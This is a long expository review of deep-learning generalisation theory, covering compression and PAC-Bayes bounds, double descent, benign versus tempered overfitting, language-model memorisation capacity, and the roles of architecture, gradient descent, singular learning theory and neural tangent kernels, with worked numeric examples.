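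In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of that paper, argued more broadly that PAC-Bayes and related frameworks already account for behaviour that researchers treat as mysterious, such as the success of overparameterised networks. The weighted union bound supports him on one important point, because a class can contain networks that memorise any set of labels without raising the error bound for a network with a short description. This removes the apparent contradiction between fitting random labels and generalising from true ones.

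In Sullivan's terms, this is a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would also need evidence that real networks generalise because they are compressible, and Zhou and colleagues provide some. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with varying shares of random labels, then set more and more of its weights to zero. Every version could lose half its weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Beyond that point, accuracy fell faster for networks trained with more random labels, so networks that had memorised more were harder to compress, as the theory predicts.

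Zhang and Louis examined the two parts of the 2022 compression bounds separately, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew, while the KL divergence hardly changed. Ordinary networks often have almost no training error, so they argue that the bounds mostly measure how well the compression works. They also object that a measure of complexity should reflect how the difficulty of the task changes with more data.

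The ImageNet result supports their first objection. By the simple formula, a 46.3-kilobyte file adds only about 32 points to the bound, so more than 60 of the 94 points must come from the compressed network's mistakes on its training images. Such a bound shows that a small, inaccurate network does not overfit much, as classical theory would predict. It does little to explain why a network that fits its training images far better also does well on new ones.

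The flat KL divergence is weaker evidence. If the experimenters fix the number of adjustable parameters in the compressed network, the file size can grow only a little with the training set. The original method searches for the best degree of compression, and repeating that search for each training set might produce larger files when there is more data. The bound can also improve when the file size is constant, because the file size's contribution to the bound still falls in proportion to 1/√n.

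The objection about training error applies less to Zhu and colleagues' student models, which stay close to their teachers in accuracy. They point out that the bound depends only on the final model, so they could use a much more flexible teacher to find it. For the same reason, however, the theorem cannot explain why training finds a compressible solution when others fit the data equally well. Zhou and colleagues leave open which properties of networks make them compressible. Dziugaite and Roy suggest asking first whether stochastic gradient descent tends to reach regions where the weights can change without much effect on the error.

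## Why a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well

Compression bounds give weak guarantees for a network that has memorised wrong labels. Suppose 10% of 50,000 training labels, in ten categories, are wrong at random. A network that fits them all takes at least 39,000 bits to describe on average, so the bound on its generalisation gap is at least 52 percentage points. Yet in the random-label experiment, the small Inception network fitted partly wrong labels exactly and still learned the pattern in the correct ones.

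A model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, including the noise. Statisticians long regarded interpolation as a warning sign because of the trade-off between bias and variance.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

The trade-off is easiest to state for regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample, and recording its predictions for one new input. The bias is the difference between the average prediction and the best possible one. The variance measures how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. The expected squared error is:

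noise variance + bias² + variance

For example, suppose the best prediction is 10 and the labels vary around it with a variance of 1. If the models predict 9 on average, with a variance of 4, their expected squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

A straight line fitted to a curved pattern has high bias but changes little from one sample to the next. A flexible curve that passes through every training point has less bias, but it changes whenever the noise does. In the classical view, making a model more flexible lowers bias and raises variance, so test error first falls and then rises in a U shape.

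The bias-variance decomposition always holds for squared error, but it doesn't imply that extra flexibility eventually does more harm than good. That claim could be wrong for some models. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error alone cannot show how bias and variance behave, because it can fall while variance is still rising.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the U-shaped curve to models large enough to interpolate. One of their models was a network with a single hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights were random and fixed, and training set only the output weights. When several sets of output weights fitted the data exactly, training selected the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

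Belkin and colleagues trained this model on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of hidden nodes, or features. The test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training example. At that peak it could not classify new digits. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

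Their explanation is that a larger model has more ways to fit the same data, including smoother ones with a smaller norm. In an example with ten data points, the norm of the fitted weights, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the one with 4,000 features was smoother.

The peak was already known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work on simple learning models from as early as 1989. The open question was whether modern networks behave the same way.

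In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 image networks, five-layer convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. They varied the networks' width and randomly mislabelled up to 20% of the training images. They trained most of the ResNets for 4,000 passes through the data.

| Task and network | No label noise | With label noise |
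|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Plateau, no peak | Peak at 5% to 20% |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network | Peak with Adam, none with stochastic gradient descent | Peak at 10% and 20% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | Peak | Peak at 10% and 20% |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | Peak | Not reported |
| Translation, transformer | Peak | Not reported |

The peak without label noise seems fragile. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) followed the ResNet18 set-up. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, it found a peak in the test loss, but no peak in the share of misclassified images until 20% of the labels were wrong.

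Nakkiran and colleagues predict the position of the peak in test error from effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure still reaches about zero error. This complexity increases with training time, so a large network can cross the threshold during training, and its test error may fall, rise and fall again. More data can also raise test error. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000 because the larger set brought them close to the threshold.

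Unlike Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the labels, which is necessary because label noise shifts the peak towards larger networks. They hypothesise that greater complexity lowers test error except near the threshold. But they have no rule for how close counts as near, so the hypothesis is hard to refute. They also found that the peak usually disappears if training stops when test error is lowest.

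### How weak directions absorb noise

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that effectively only one model fits the data at the threshold, and that forcing it to fit noisy labels distorts its predictions everywhere. Larger models can fit the data in many ways, some of which barely distort their predictions. Linear regression is simple enough for researchers to test this idea mathematically.

A linear model multiplies each of p features by a weight and adds up the results. With more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest norm, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes.

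Suppose first that the labels are pure noise, so the best prediction is always zero. The features are independent, normally distributed and equally strong. With n training examples, standard results about random matrices give the average squared error that fitting the noise adds on new inputs, as a multiple of the noise variance:

- p / (n − p − 1), if p is less than n − 1
- n / (p − n − 1), if p is greater than n + 1

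| Features, with 100 training examples | Added error, in multiples of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 features, the model fits 100 meaningless labels exactly and still predicts almost zero for new inputs. But it would also learn very little of a real pattern, because the minimum-norm solution recovers, on average, only a fraction n/p of the true weights (100/10,000, or 1%). To fit noise harmlessly and still learn a real pattern, the model needs features of unequal strength.

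In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. They divide the inputs into directions, which are weighted combinations of features, and measure each direction's strength by its variance. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 20 strong directions that carry the signal, each with a variance of 1, and 100,000 weak directions, each with a variance of 0.0001.

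The weak part of each input is a list of 100,000 small numbers whose squares add up to about 10. To raise the prediction for one training example by 1, the learner can add a tenth of that example's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction for another input by only about 0.003, because the two inputs' weak parts are nearly uncorrelated. The learner can therefore fit each noisy label separately with little effect on other predictions. The effects of 1,000 such adjustments partly cancel out on a new input, and together they add about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error.

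The learner could fit the signal in the same way, one example at a time, but the sum of squared weights would be larger. A weight of 1 on a strong direction adds 1 to that sum and helps fit all 1,000 examples. Making the same predictions through the weak directions would add about 100. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits about 99% of the signal through the strong directions, and that part of the fit carries over to new inputs.

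The strong directions are not immune to noise. Estimating 20 weights from 1,000 noisy examples adds about 20/1,000, or 2%, of the noise variance, as in ordinary regression. Bartlett and colleagues' general estimate combines the two effects, where σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective rank of the rest:

error added by noise ≈ σ² × ( k/n + n/R )

The effective rank is the square of the sum of the weak directions' variances, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of directions if they are all equally strong, and is lower otherwise. For example, two directions with variances of 3 and 1 have an effective rank of 16/10, or 1.6. In the main example R is 100,000, so the estimate is:

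σ² × ( 20/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 ) = 0.03σ²

Fitting every noisy label exactly therefore adds about 3% of the noise variance. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, so 3% is a rough estimate.

The total variance of the weak directions must also be small enough. If each had a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.0001, fitting the signal separately for each example through the weak directions would take smaller weights than fitting it through the strong ones. The solution would keep only about 9% of the signal in the strong directions and would predict badly even without noise.

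### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem does not directly cover neural networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models, but their features do not meet the theorem's independence assumption. This matters because the outcome can differ greatly between normally distributed data and other data, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* reports.

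The theorem also favours problems with many more directions than examples. In practice, researchers collect more images without changing the number of pixels. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore asked what happens to noisy problems of a fixed dimension as the training set grows without limit. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Benign: the error approaches the lowest possible level.
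- Tempered: the error settles above that level, but the model still does better than guessing.
- Catastrophic: a classifier ends up no better than guessing, or a regression error grows without limit.

A program that copies the label of the most similar training image shows tempered overfitting. If 20% of the labels in a two-category task are wrong at random, it will misclassify about 20% of new images, however many training examples it has. The outcome becomes benign if the program instead takes a majority vote among several similar images and uses slowly more of them as the training set grows, but it then no longer fits every training label.

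Mallinar and colleagues trained a ResNet to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, varying the share of wrong labels. When they trained the network until it fitted every label, the overfitting was tempered, meaning that test error rose with the share of wrong labels and adding more training images did not remove the effect. In their classification tasks, each extra percentage point of wrong labels eventually added roughly one point of test error.

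The outcome was close to benign when training stopped early. An early-stopped ResNet trained on images of house numbers approached zero test error as the training set grew, even when many of the training labels were wrong. A simpler network behaved similarly on handwritten digits after a single pass through the data. In an experiment with artificial data, test error was almost as low as possible early in training, then rose once the network began to fit the noise.

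Their theory supports the same conclusion. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, whose training is equivalent to a form of linear regression, they calculate that interpolation adds an error of about σ²/d, where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. With ten dimensions, this is 10% of the noise variance, and more data does not reduce it. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but it closely matched their simulations.

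Real networks can interpolate noisy data and still predict well, but interpolation does some harm. The linear theory correctly suggests that a model can confine much of the damage from wrong labels to the training examples, but it does not justify expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network that has fitted noisy medical records. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size, and they leave open whether interpolation could be benign on other tasks.

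### What counts as a larger model

Double descent seems to contradict the classical trade-off only if a model with more weights is more complex. Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees casts doubt on this assumption. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and ends in one of several leaves, each with its own prediction. They increased the number of leaves up to the threshold, then averaged the predictions of more and more trees. The test error fell again, which classical statistics would also predict because averaging reduces variance.

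*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) questions measuring a model's complexity by counting its parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) agrees that such counts may be misleading for non-linear models. If so, the second descent could occur because larger models end up simpler in the way that matters for prediction.

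There is some evidence for this in neural networks. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* measured effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the training data determine. In ResNet18s of different widths, effective dimensionality rose and fell with the test loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* adds that beyond the peak in test loss, larger networks can be more compressible, which lowers their PAC-Bayes bounds.

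The objection weakens double descent as an argument against classical theory, but a network just large enough to fit noisy data can still predict worse than a larger one. Effective dimensionality depends on the trained network, so it doesn't explain why training a larger network tends to produce a simpler function.

### How much a language model can memorise

Effective model complexity is measured in examples, but some examples contain more to memorise than others. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits instead.

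They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options, so it contained 11 bits, and a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Since no sequence helped to predict another, a model could do better than guessing only by memorising.

The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset until it reached about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with one million weights can store about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

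With real text, a model can also learn patterns that apply to other passages. Morris and colleagues found that test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded it. They suggest that a model without enough room to store each passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common. The timing fits this explanation, but a larger training set also provides more evidence about the language, so the lack of storage may not be the only cause.

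Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At an estimated 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If the estimate holds for a model this large, the model could still store many individual passages but not come close to memorising all its training data. It is therefore a poor example of the interpolation that double descent and benign overfitting describe.

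### Training on each example once

Developers have enough text to train a language model on most passages about once, so before each update the model usually predicts a passage it has not trained on. If the passages are independent draws from one distribution, the model's average loss on the next passage equals its average loss on new text. The training loss recorded before each update therefore works like a test loss for the model at that moment.

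If the program that memorises images has to label each image before storing it, its accuracy in a single pass is about 10%, which shows that it is a poor classifier. A network trained for a single pass on random labels would also stay at about 10%. Only repeated training on the same examples produces perfect training accuracy together with useless predictions.

A version of Hoeffding's inequality covers such a sequence of predictions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the error rate recorded over 10,000 examples is, with 95% confidence, within about 1.4 percentage points of the average population error of the versions of the model that made the predictions during training. A test set of that size gives the same margin. The inequality doesn't bound the error of the final model, which the engineers still have to test separately.

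Real training only approximates this ideal. Web text contains copies, and Morris and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of the sequences in even a carefully cleaned collection became duplicates when they cut the text into 64-token pieces. Their capacity measurements used at least 250 passes through each random dataset, so they do not show how much a model memorises in one pass.

Single-pass training may also help explain why double descent rarely appears in studies of how language models improve with size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* attributes its absence to early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which can prevent a model from fitting its training data exactly.

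The puzzle with models that interpolate is why they can fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well. A model trained on text in a single pass doesn't fit its data exactly, so the questions are instead why an update based on one passage improves predictions for other passages, and why the error falls as quickly as it does with more data.

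## How architecture and gradient descent favour some solutions

A network large enough to fit its training data exactly can usually do so in many ways, some of which are useless for new data. Engineers could train a network that fits a set of correctly labelled images but misclassifies most others by adding a much larger number of wrongly labelled images to the training data. Ordinary training rarely produces such a network, although it would fit the correctly labelled images just as well. The reason must be the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

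This bias could come from the architecture. If most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data, almost any method of fitting the training data will find a good setting. Alternatively, good settings could be rare, but gradient descent could tend to find them.

### What random weights compute

A single node with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. If each random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative in one draw out of 128 on average, and the node then answers "no" to every input. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) yes-or-no functions. If random weights produced all of these equally often, the function that always answers "no" would occur on average only once in 2¹²⁸ draws.

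A single node cannot compute most of these functions, but more flexible networks also favour simple functions. In 2019, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested a network with seven inputs of this kind and two hidden layers of 40 nodes. They drew ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded the function that each one computed. Some functions appeared many times, although the chance of seeing any function even twice would be less than one in a billion billion if all were equally likely. The functions that recurred tended to be simple. The researchers measured simplicity by how much a compression algorithm could shorten a function's 128 answers, written as a string of zeros and ones.

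A mild bias towards simple functions would have little effect, because complex functions vastly outnumber them. About 2ᴷ functions have a description of K bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of functions. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that the bias of typical networks is strong enough to cancel this growth. For example, if each K-bit function has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, all the 10-bit functions together are about as likely as all the 100-bit functions together.

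A simple function can still be wrong. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, note that networks with random weights can be biased towards giving every input the same label. On a small training set with two categories, this can make them less likely than coin tosses to label every example correctly. The architecture's preference helps only if it favours the correct function, which depends on the data.

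### A bound based on random weights

The PAC-Bayes theorem turns this preference into a generalisation bound. Let the prior P be the distribution of functions that random weights produce, and let p be the probability that such a function fits all n training labels. Let Q be the same distribution restricted to functions that fit. Every function in Q is then 1/p times as likely as it was in P, so the divergence KL(Q‖P) is exactly ln(1/p). For networks with no training errors, a tighter version of the theorem gives:

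R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−( ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n)

Suppose there are 10,000 images in two categories and the confidence level is 95%. If random weights fit the true labels with probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, the ceiling on the error is about 9%. For random labels, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on average, because the probabilities of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings add up to 1. The ceiling is then 50%, the error rate of guessing. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, as the random-label experiment requires.

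These probabilities are too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting, so researchers approximate the random network by an infinitely wide one, for which the calculation is manageable. Zhang and Louis tested the resulting bound on 10,000 clothing images in two categories, and it rose smoothly as they made more of the labels wrong. The bound also correctly ranked handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and reflected how quickly the error on each fell as the training set grew.

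The guarantee covers the average network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which may differ from a trained network. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like such a random draw. Peleg and Hein object that this argument relies on infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks.

### Singular learning theory

The quantity ln(1/p) is a special case of the free energy in singular learning theory, a framework that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The free energy measures how badly random weights explain the training data on average, with low values for a good explanation. When the training set is large, it is approximately:

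free energy ≈ n × L + λ × ln n

Here L is the average training loss at the best weights, so the first term measures fit. The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. The share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. With n examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Their share is about n^(−λ), and the negative natural log of this share is about λ × ln n.

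In a regular model, where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is a² + b². The loss is small only when both weights are close to zero, so λ is 1. About 0.008% of the possible settings of the weights have a loss below 0.0001.

Now suppose the model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is proportional to a²b², so it is small when either weight is close to zero. About 5.6% of the settings now have a²b² below 0.0001, and λ is only 1/2. Similarly, if a node in a large network has outgoing weights of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. With many such redundancies, λ can be far below half the number of weights.

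The theory also predicts an average excess loss on new data of about λ/n when one averages predictions over all weights in proportion to how well they explain the training data. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the excess loss would be 10 if λ were half the number of weights, but only 0.01 if λ were 500. This is why the LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* claims that "overparametrized" models aren't really overparameterised. The post also rejects the common idea that generalisation comes only from finding broad basins in the loss. The two-weight example supports this objection, since λ depends on the shape of the whole low-loss region, not just on the curvature at one point.

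The balance between fit and λ can change with the amount of data. Suppose one group of weight settings has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a λ 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the worse fit adds 10 to the free energy and the lower λ subtracts 69, so the simpler group has the lower free energy. With 10,000 examples, these amounts are 100 and 92, so the more accurate group does. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers in this tradition want to understand training as a series of such transitions.

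The formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data for a network of fixed size. It also describes a distribution over weight settings that favours those that fit the data well, and training does not produce this distribution directly. The value of λ depends on the unknown distribution that generated the data. Singular learning theory shows that a network can be much less complex than its number of weights suggests. To explain why a trained network generalises, someone would have to estimate λ for that network and show that training leads to settings where λ is low.

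### What gradient descent prefers

The clearest result about the optimiser concerns linear classifiers. If one flat boundary can separate two categories of training examples, many others can too. The maximum-margin separator is the one farthest from the nearest examples. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the standard logistic loss converges to the direction of this separator, even though the loss has no explicit term for the margin.

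The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every example is on the correct side of the boundary. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the closer one has about 150 times as much influence. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. The examples nearest to the boundary therefore end up determining its direction. Convergence is very slow, because the difference from the final direction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the difference that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

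*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists other preferences that theorists have found, for small weights when training minimises squared error and for low-rank solutions in linear networks. A deep linear network has several layers but no non-linear functions, so it computes a linear function overall. Simon and colleagues explain that, under suitable starting conditions, such a network learns the relationship between inputs and outputs one component at a time, starting with the strongest. A component ten times as strong as another takes roughly a tenth as long to learn. If noise produces only weak components, stopping training early leaves out most of the noise, which may partly explain why early stopping limited the harm from wrong labels in the experiments on tempered overfitting.

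These preferences do not guarantee good predictions. A linear classifier with more features than training examples can usually separate randomly labelled examples too, and gradient descent will then find the widest margin for those labels. Preferring a wide margin helps only if the true labels allow a wider margin than arbitrary ones do. For ordinary deep networks, nobody has established a preference as precise as the one Soudry and colleagues proved. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys the results and concludes that theoretical understanding of generalisation is still limited. The computer scientist Roi Livni told Communications of the ACM that attempts to characterise a bias towards smoother solutions had failed. He compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack and said the truth might be that "the needle is not there".

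### Stability and step size

In 2016, Hardt, Recht and Singer studied how much the result of stochastic gradient descent depends on any one training example. They compared two runs that start from the same weights and take examples in the same order, but whose training sets differ in one example. The runs are identical until that example comes up. If the learning rate is η and no gradient is longer than G, a step on the differing example moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2ηG. If the loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, and the steps are small enough, steps on the shared examples do not move them further apart.

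In T steps on n examples, the differing one comes up about T/n times. The final weights therefore differ by at most 2ηGT/n on average, and the loss on any input by at most G times as much. An algorithm this insensitive to single examples cannot have memorised them, and the expected gap between training loss and population loss obeys the same limit:

expected gap ≤ 2ηG²T / n

With G = 1, η = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the ceiling is 0.02 after one pass through the data. It reaches 1 after 50 passes, which makes it vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The theorem supports the idea that short training limits overfitting, but practical networks often train for much longer.

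The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so small differences between the runs can grow. Hardt, Recht and Singer also proved a version for non-convex losses, but it requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. The limit also doesn't depend on the labels, so the random-label experiment rules it out as an explanation.

Another common proposal is that gradient descent tends to find flat regions, where changing the weights slightly has little effect on the loss. Large steps do limit sharpness, defined here as the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. Suppose the loss in one direction is s × w²/2. Each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs, so w shrinks towards the minimum only if s is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is 200. If s is 190, the factor is −0.9 and w shrinks, but if s is 210, the factor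 is −1.1 and w moves further from the minimum with each step.

Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for each step. The sharpness, which is the maximum curvature of the loss, rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. This condition is called the edge of stability. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stays there by showing that growing swings in the weights push them towards flatter regions. They have no quantitative explanation for why it rises to that level in realistic networks.

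The large comparisons of generalisation measures did not settle whether flatness improves predictions. Peleg and Hein call the connection unclear, and Simon and colleagues treat how these changes in the training path affect the finished network as an open problem.

### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

If gradient descent is what makes networks generalise, networks that fit the data by other means should generalise badly. An early test in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the same image network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that do not follow the gradient. All 13 versions generalised much better than a linear model. But each method still improved the weights step by step, so they could have shared a bias.

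In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) fitted networks without gradient descent. Their guess-and-check method draws random weights until a network gets every training label right. This is feasible only for tiny training sets. Coin tosses would match 16 two-way labels about once in 65,000 attempts, but 32 labels only about once in four billion. They therefore used 2 to 32 training images from two categories of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, and they concluded that generalisation depends little on the optimiser.

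Peleg and Hein found a flaw in this comparison. Chiang and colleagues started gradient descent with weights drawn from between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. Large weights produce large scores, so as soon as the network gets every training image right, the loss and its gradients are almost zero and training practically stops. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a whole layer of the network by a positive number doesn't change its predictions.

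Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, using each method to produce 2,000 networks that fit them. With the large starting weights, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard starting scale, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. They also varied the size of the network, using small training sets from both collections.

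| Change to the network | Effect on guess-and-check | Effect on gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starting scale | Almost none | 83.6% to 96.3% |
| Wider layers | Little or none | More accurate |
| More layers | Less accurate | The same or less accurate |

Both the architecture and gradient descent favour solutions that generalise. When weights are drawn at random until a network fits 16 training images, the network classifies about 83% of new images correctly, against 50% for guessing, and only the architecture can account for this. Gradient descent removes almost four fifths of the remaining errors. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by this guess-and-check method. It improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted the training images perfectly. The best solutions must therefore be rare among those that fit.

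The experiment also suggests that wider networks predict better because gradient descent finds better solutions in them, with larger margins. The narrowest network can also classify new images accurately, since it did so after training on 400 images, but gradient descent did not find weights that did this when it had fewer images.

The results for depth are less likely to hold generally. Peleg and Hein do not claim that extra layers are harmful when data are plentiful, and their method cannot test this. For matrix factorisation, a much simpler problem, theorists have proved that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth, so the architecture's contribution seems to vary with the problem. Guess-and-check would never finish on 50,000 images, so nobody can tell whether the division between architecture and optimiser would look similar at that scale.

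### A proof about random fitting weights

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study the large-sample case. Their learner picks weights uniformly at random from all settings within fixed limits that fit the training data, which nobody could do in practice. They prove that this learner generalises if a much smaller ReLU network could also compute the correct function.

Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 nodes, with about ten million weights, and the small one has ten nodes per layer. The large network can copy the small one by using ten nodes in each layer and switching off the other 990. A switched-off node always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value. In a typical layer, about 990,000 weights are free, and only about 11,000 weights and biases have to lie in a narrow range, either to copy the small network or to keep the unused nodes off.

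The good settings therefore take up much more space than one might expect. If each constraint reduces the space by a factor of 1,000, the ten layers together reduce it by a factor of e^760,000. A setting with error rate t fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). Once tn is well above 760,000, the bad settings that fit the data take up far less space than the good ones, so a random choice among the settings that fit is very likely to be good.

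In this example, guaranteeing an error of 10% would take somewhat more than 7.6 million training examples, compared with about 690 million if all ten million weights had to be constrained. The guarantee is too weak to be useful for a real network, but it improves as the smallest adequate network gets smaller, even if nobody knows that network's size. Earlier proofs of this kind for deep networks assumed that each weight comes from a finite list of values. One allowed wrong labels, but only for yes-or-no classification by networks whose weights have two possible values.

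Madhow and Wang extend the result to data in which a share ε of the labels is wrong, and obtain an error limit of order W × ε, where W is the number of nodes per layer. With 1,000 nodes and 1% wrong labels, W × ε is 10, so the limit is vacuous. It also holds only for a range of sample sizes and eventually rises as the training set grows. The result without label errors is more informative. It gives a reason why random weights that fit the training data could do as well as they did in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but does not show that they do as well as gradient descent.

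### Infinite width and feature learning

The contributions of architecture and optimiser can be calculated together for networks with infinitely wide layers. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight in a very wide network hardly moves during training, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The output is then almost a linear function of the weight changes. How much a training step on one input x′ affects the output for another input x depends on the neural tangent kernel:

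K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all weights w

Suppose the loss is squared error, the prediction for x′ is too low by 2, the learning rate is 0.01 and K(x, x′) is 5. A gradient step on x′ then raises the output for x by about 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.1. The kernel K therefore describes which inputs the network treats as similar. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, at infinite width, the kernel does not change during training or depend on the training data.

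The architecture thus fixes the kernel, and gradient descent first learns the patterns to which the kernel responds most strongly. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can use this to accurately predict the average test error on a given task, provided they account for the structure of the inputs. The theory also reproduces double descent.

With a fixed kernel, however, the network's internal features stay as they were at random initialisation. Trained networks usually develop new features, which can greatly reduce the number of examples they need. Suppose the label is a cubic function of a single direction in a 100-dimensional input space. A kernel that treats all directions alike needs on the order of 100³, or a million, examples to learn this function, but a network that first finds the relevant direction can learn it from far fewer.

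Researchers can change how far a network's weights move during training by changing the multiplier on its output. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden nodes learns to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier, the weights have to grow a lot, and they cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. Theorists call this the rich regime. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the network is in the lazy regime, where the loss still falls but the weights barely move. The architecture, the data and the learning rule are the same in both regimes, so an explanation that mentions only these leaves out part of the inductive bias. Peleg and Hein's results also depended on the scale of the starting weights.

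For some time researchers disagreed about how much the kernel picture leaves out. Mikhail Belkin, who had led the work on double descent, told Communications of the ACM that he hoped kernels might turn out to represent everything interesting about neural networks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that an explanation has to go beyond kernels because networks learn features from data. Between 2018 and 2021, theorists showed that even infinitely wide networks can learn features if the final layer has a smaller scale. Calculations in this regime are harder, and Simon and colleagues say that each solvable model captures only part of what happens.

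### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues expect these lines of research to grow into what they call learning mechanics, a theory of training modelled on physics. It would predict averages such as test loss or sharpness, as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case guarantees, and want to derive those predictions from the basic equations of training.

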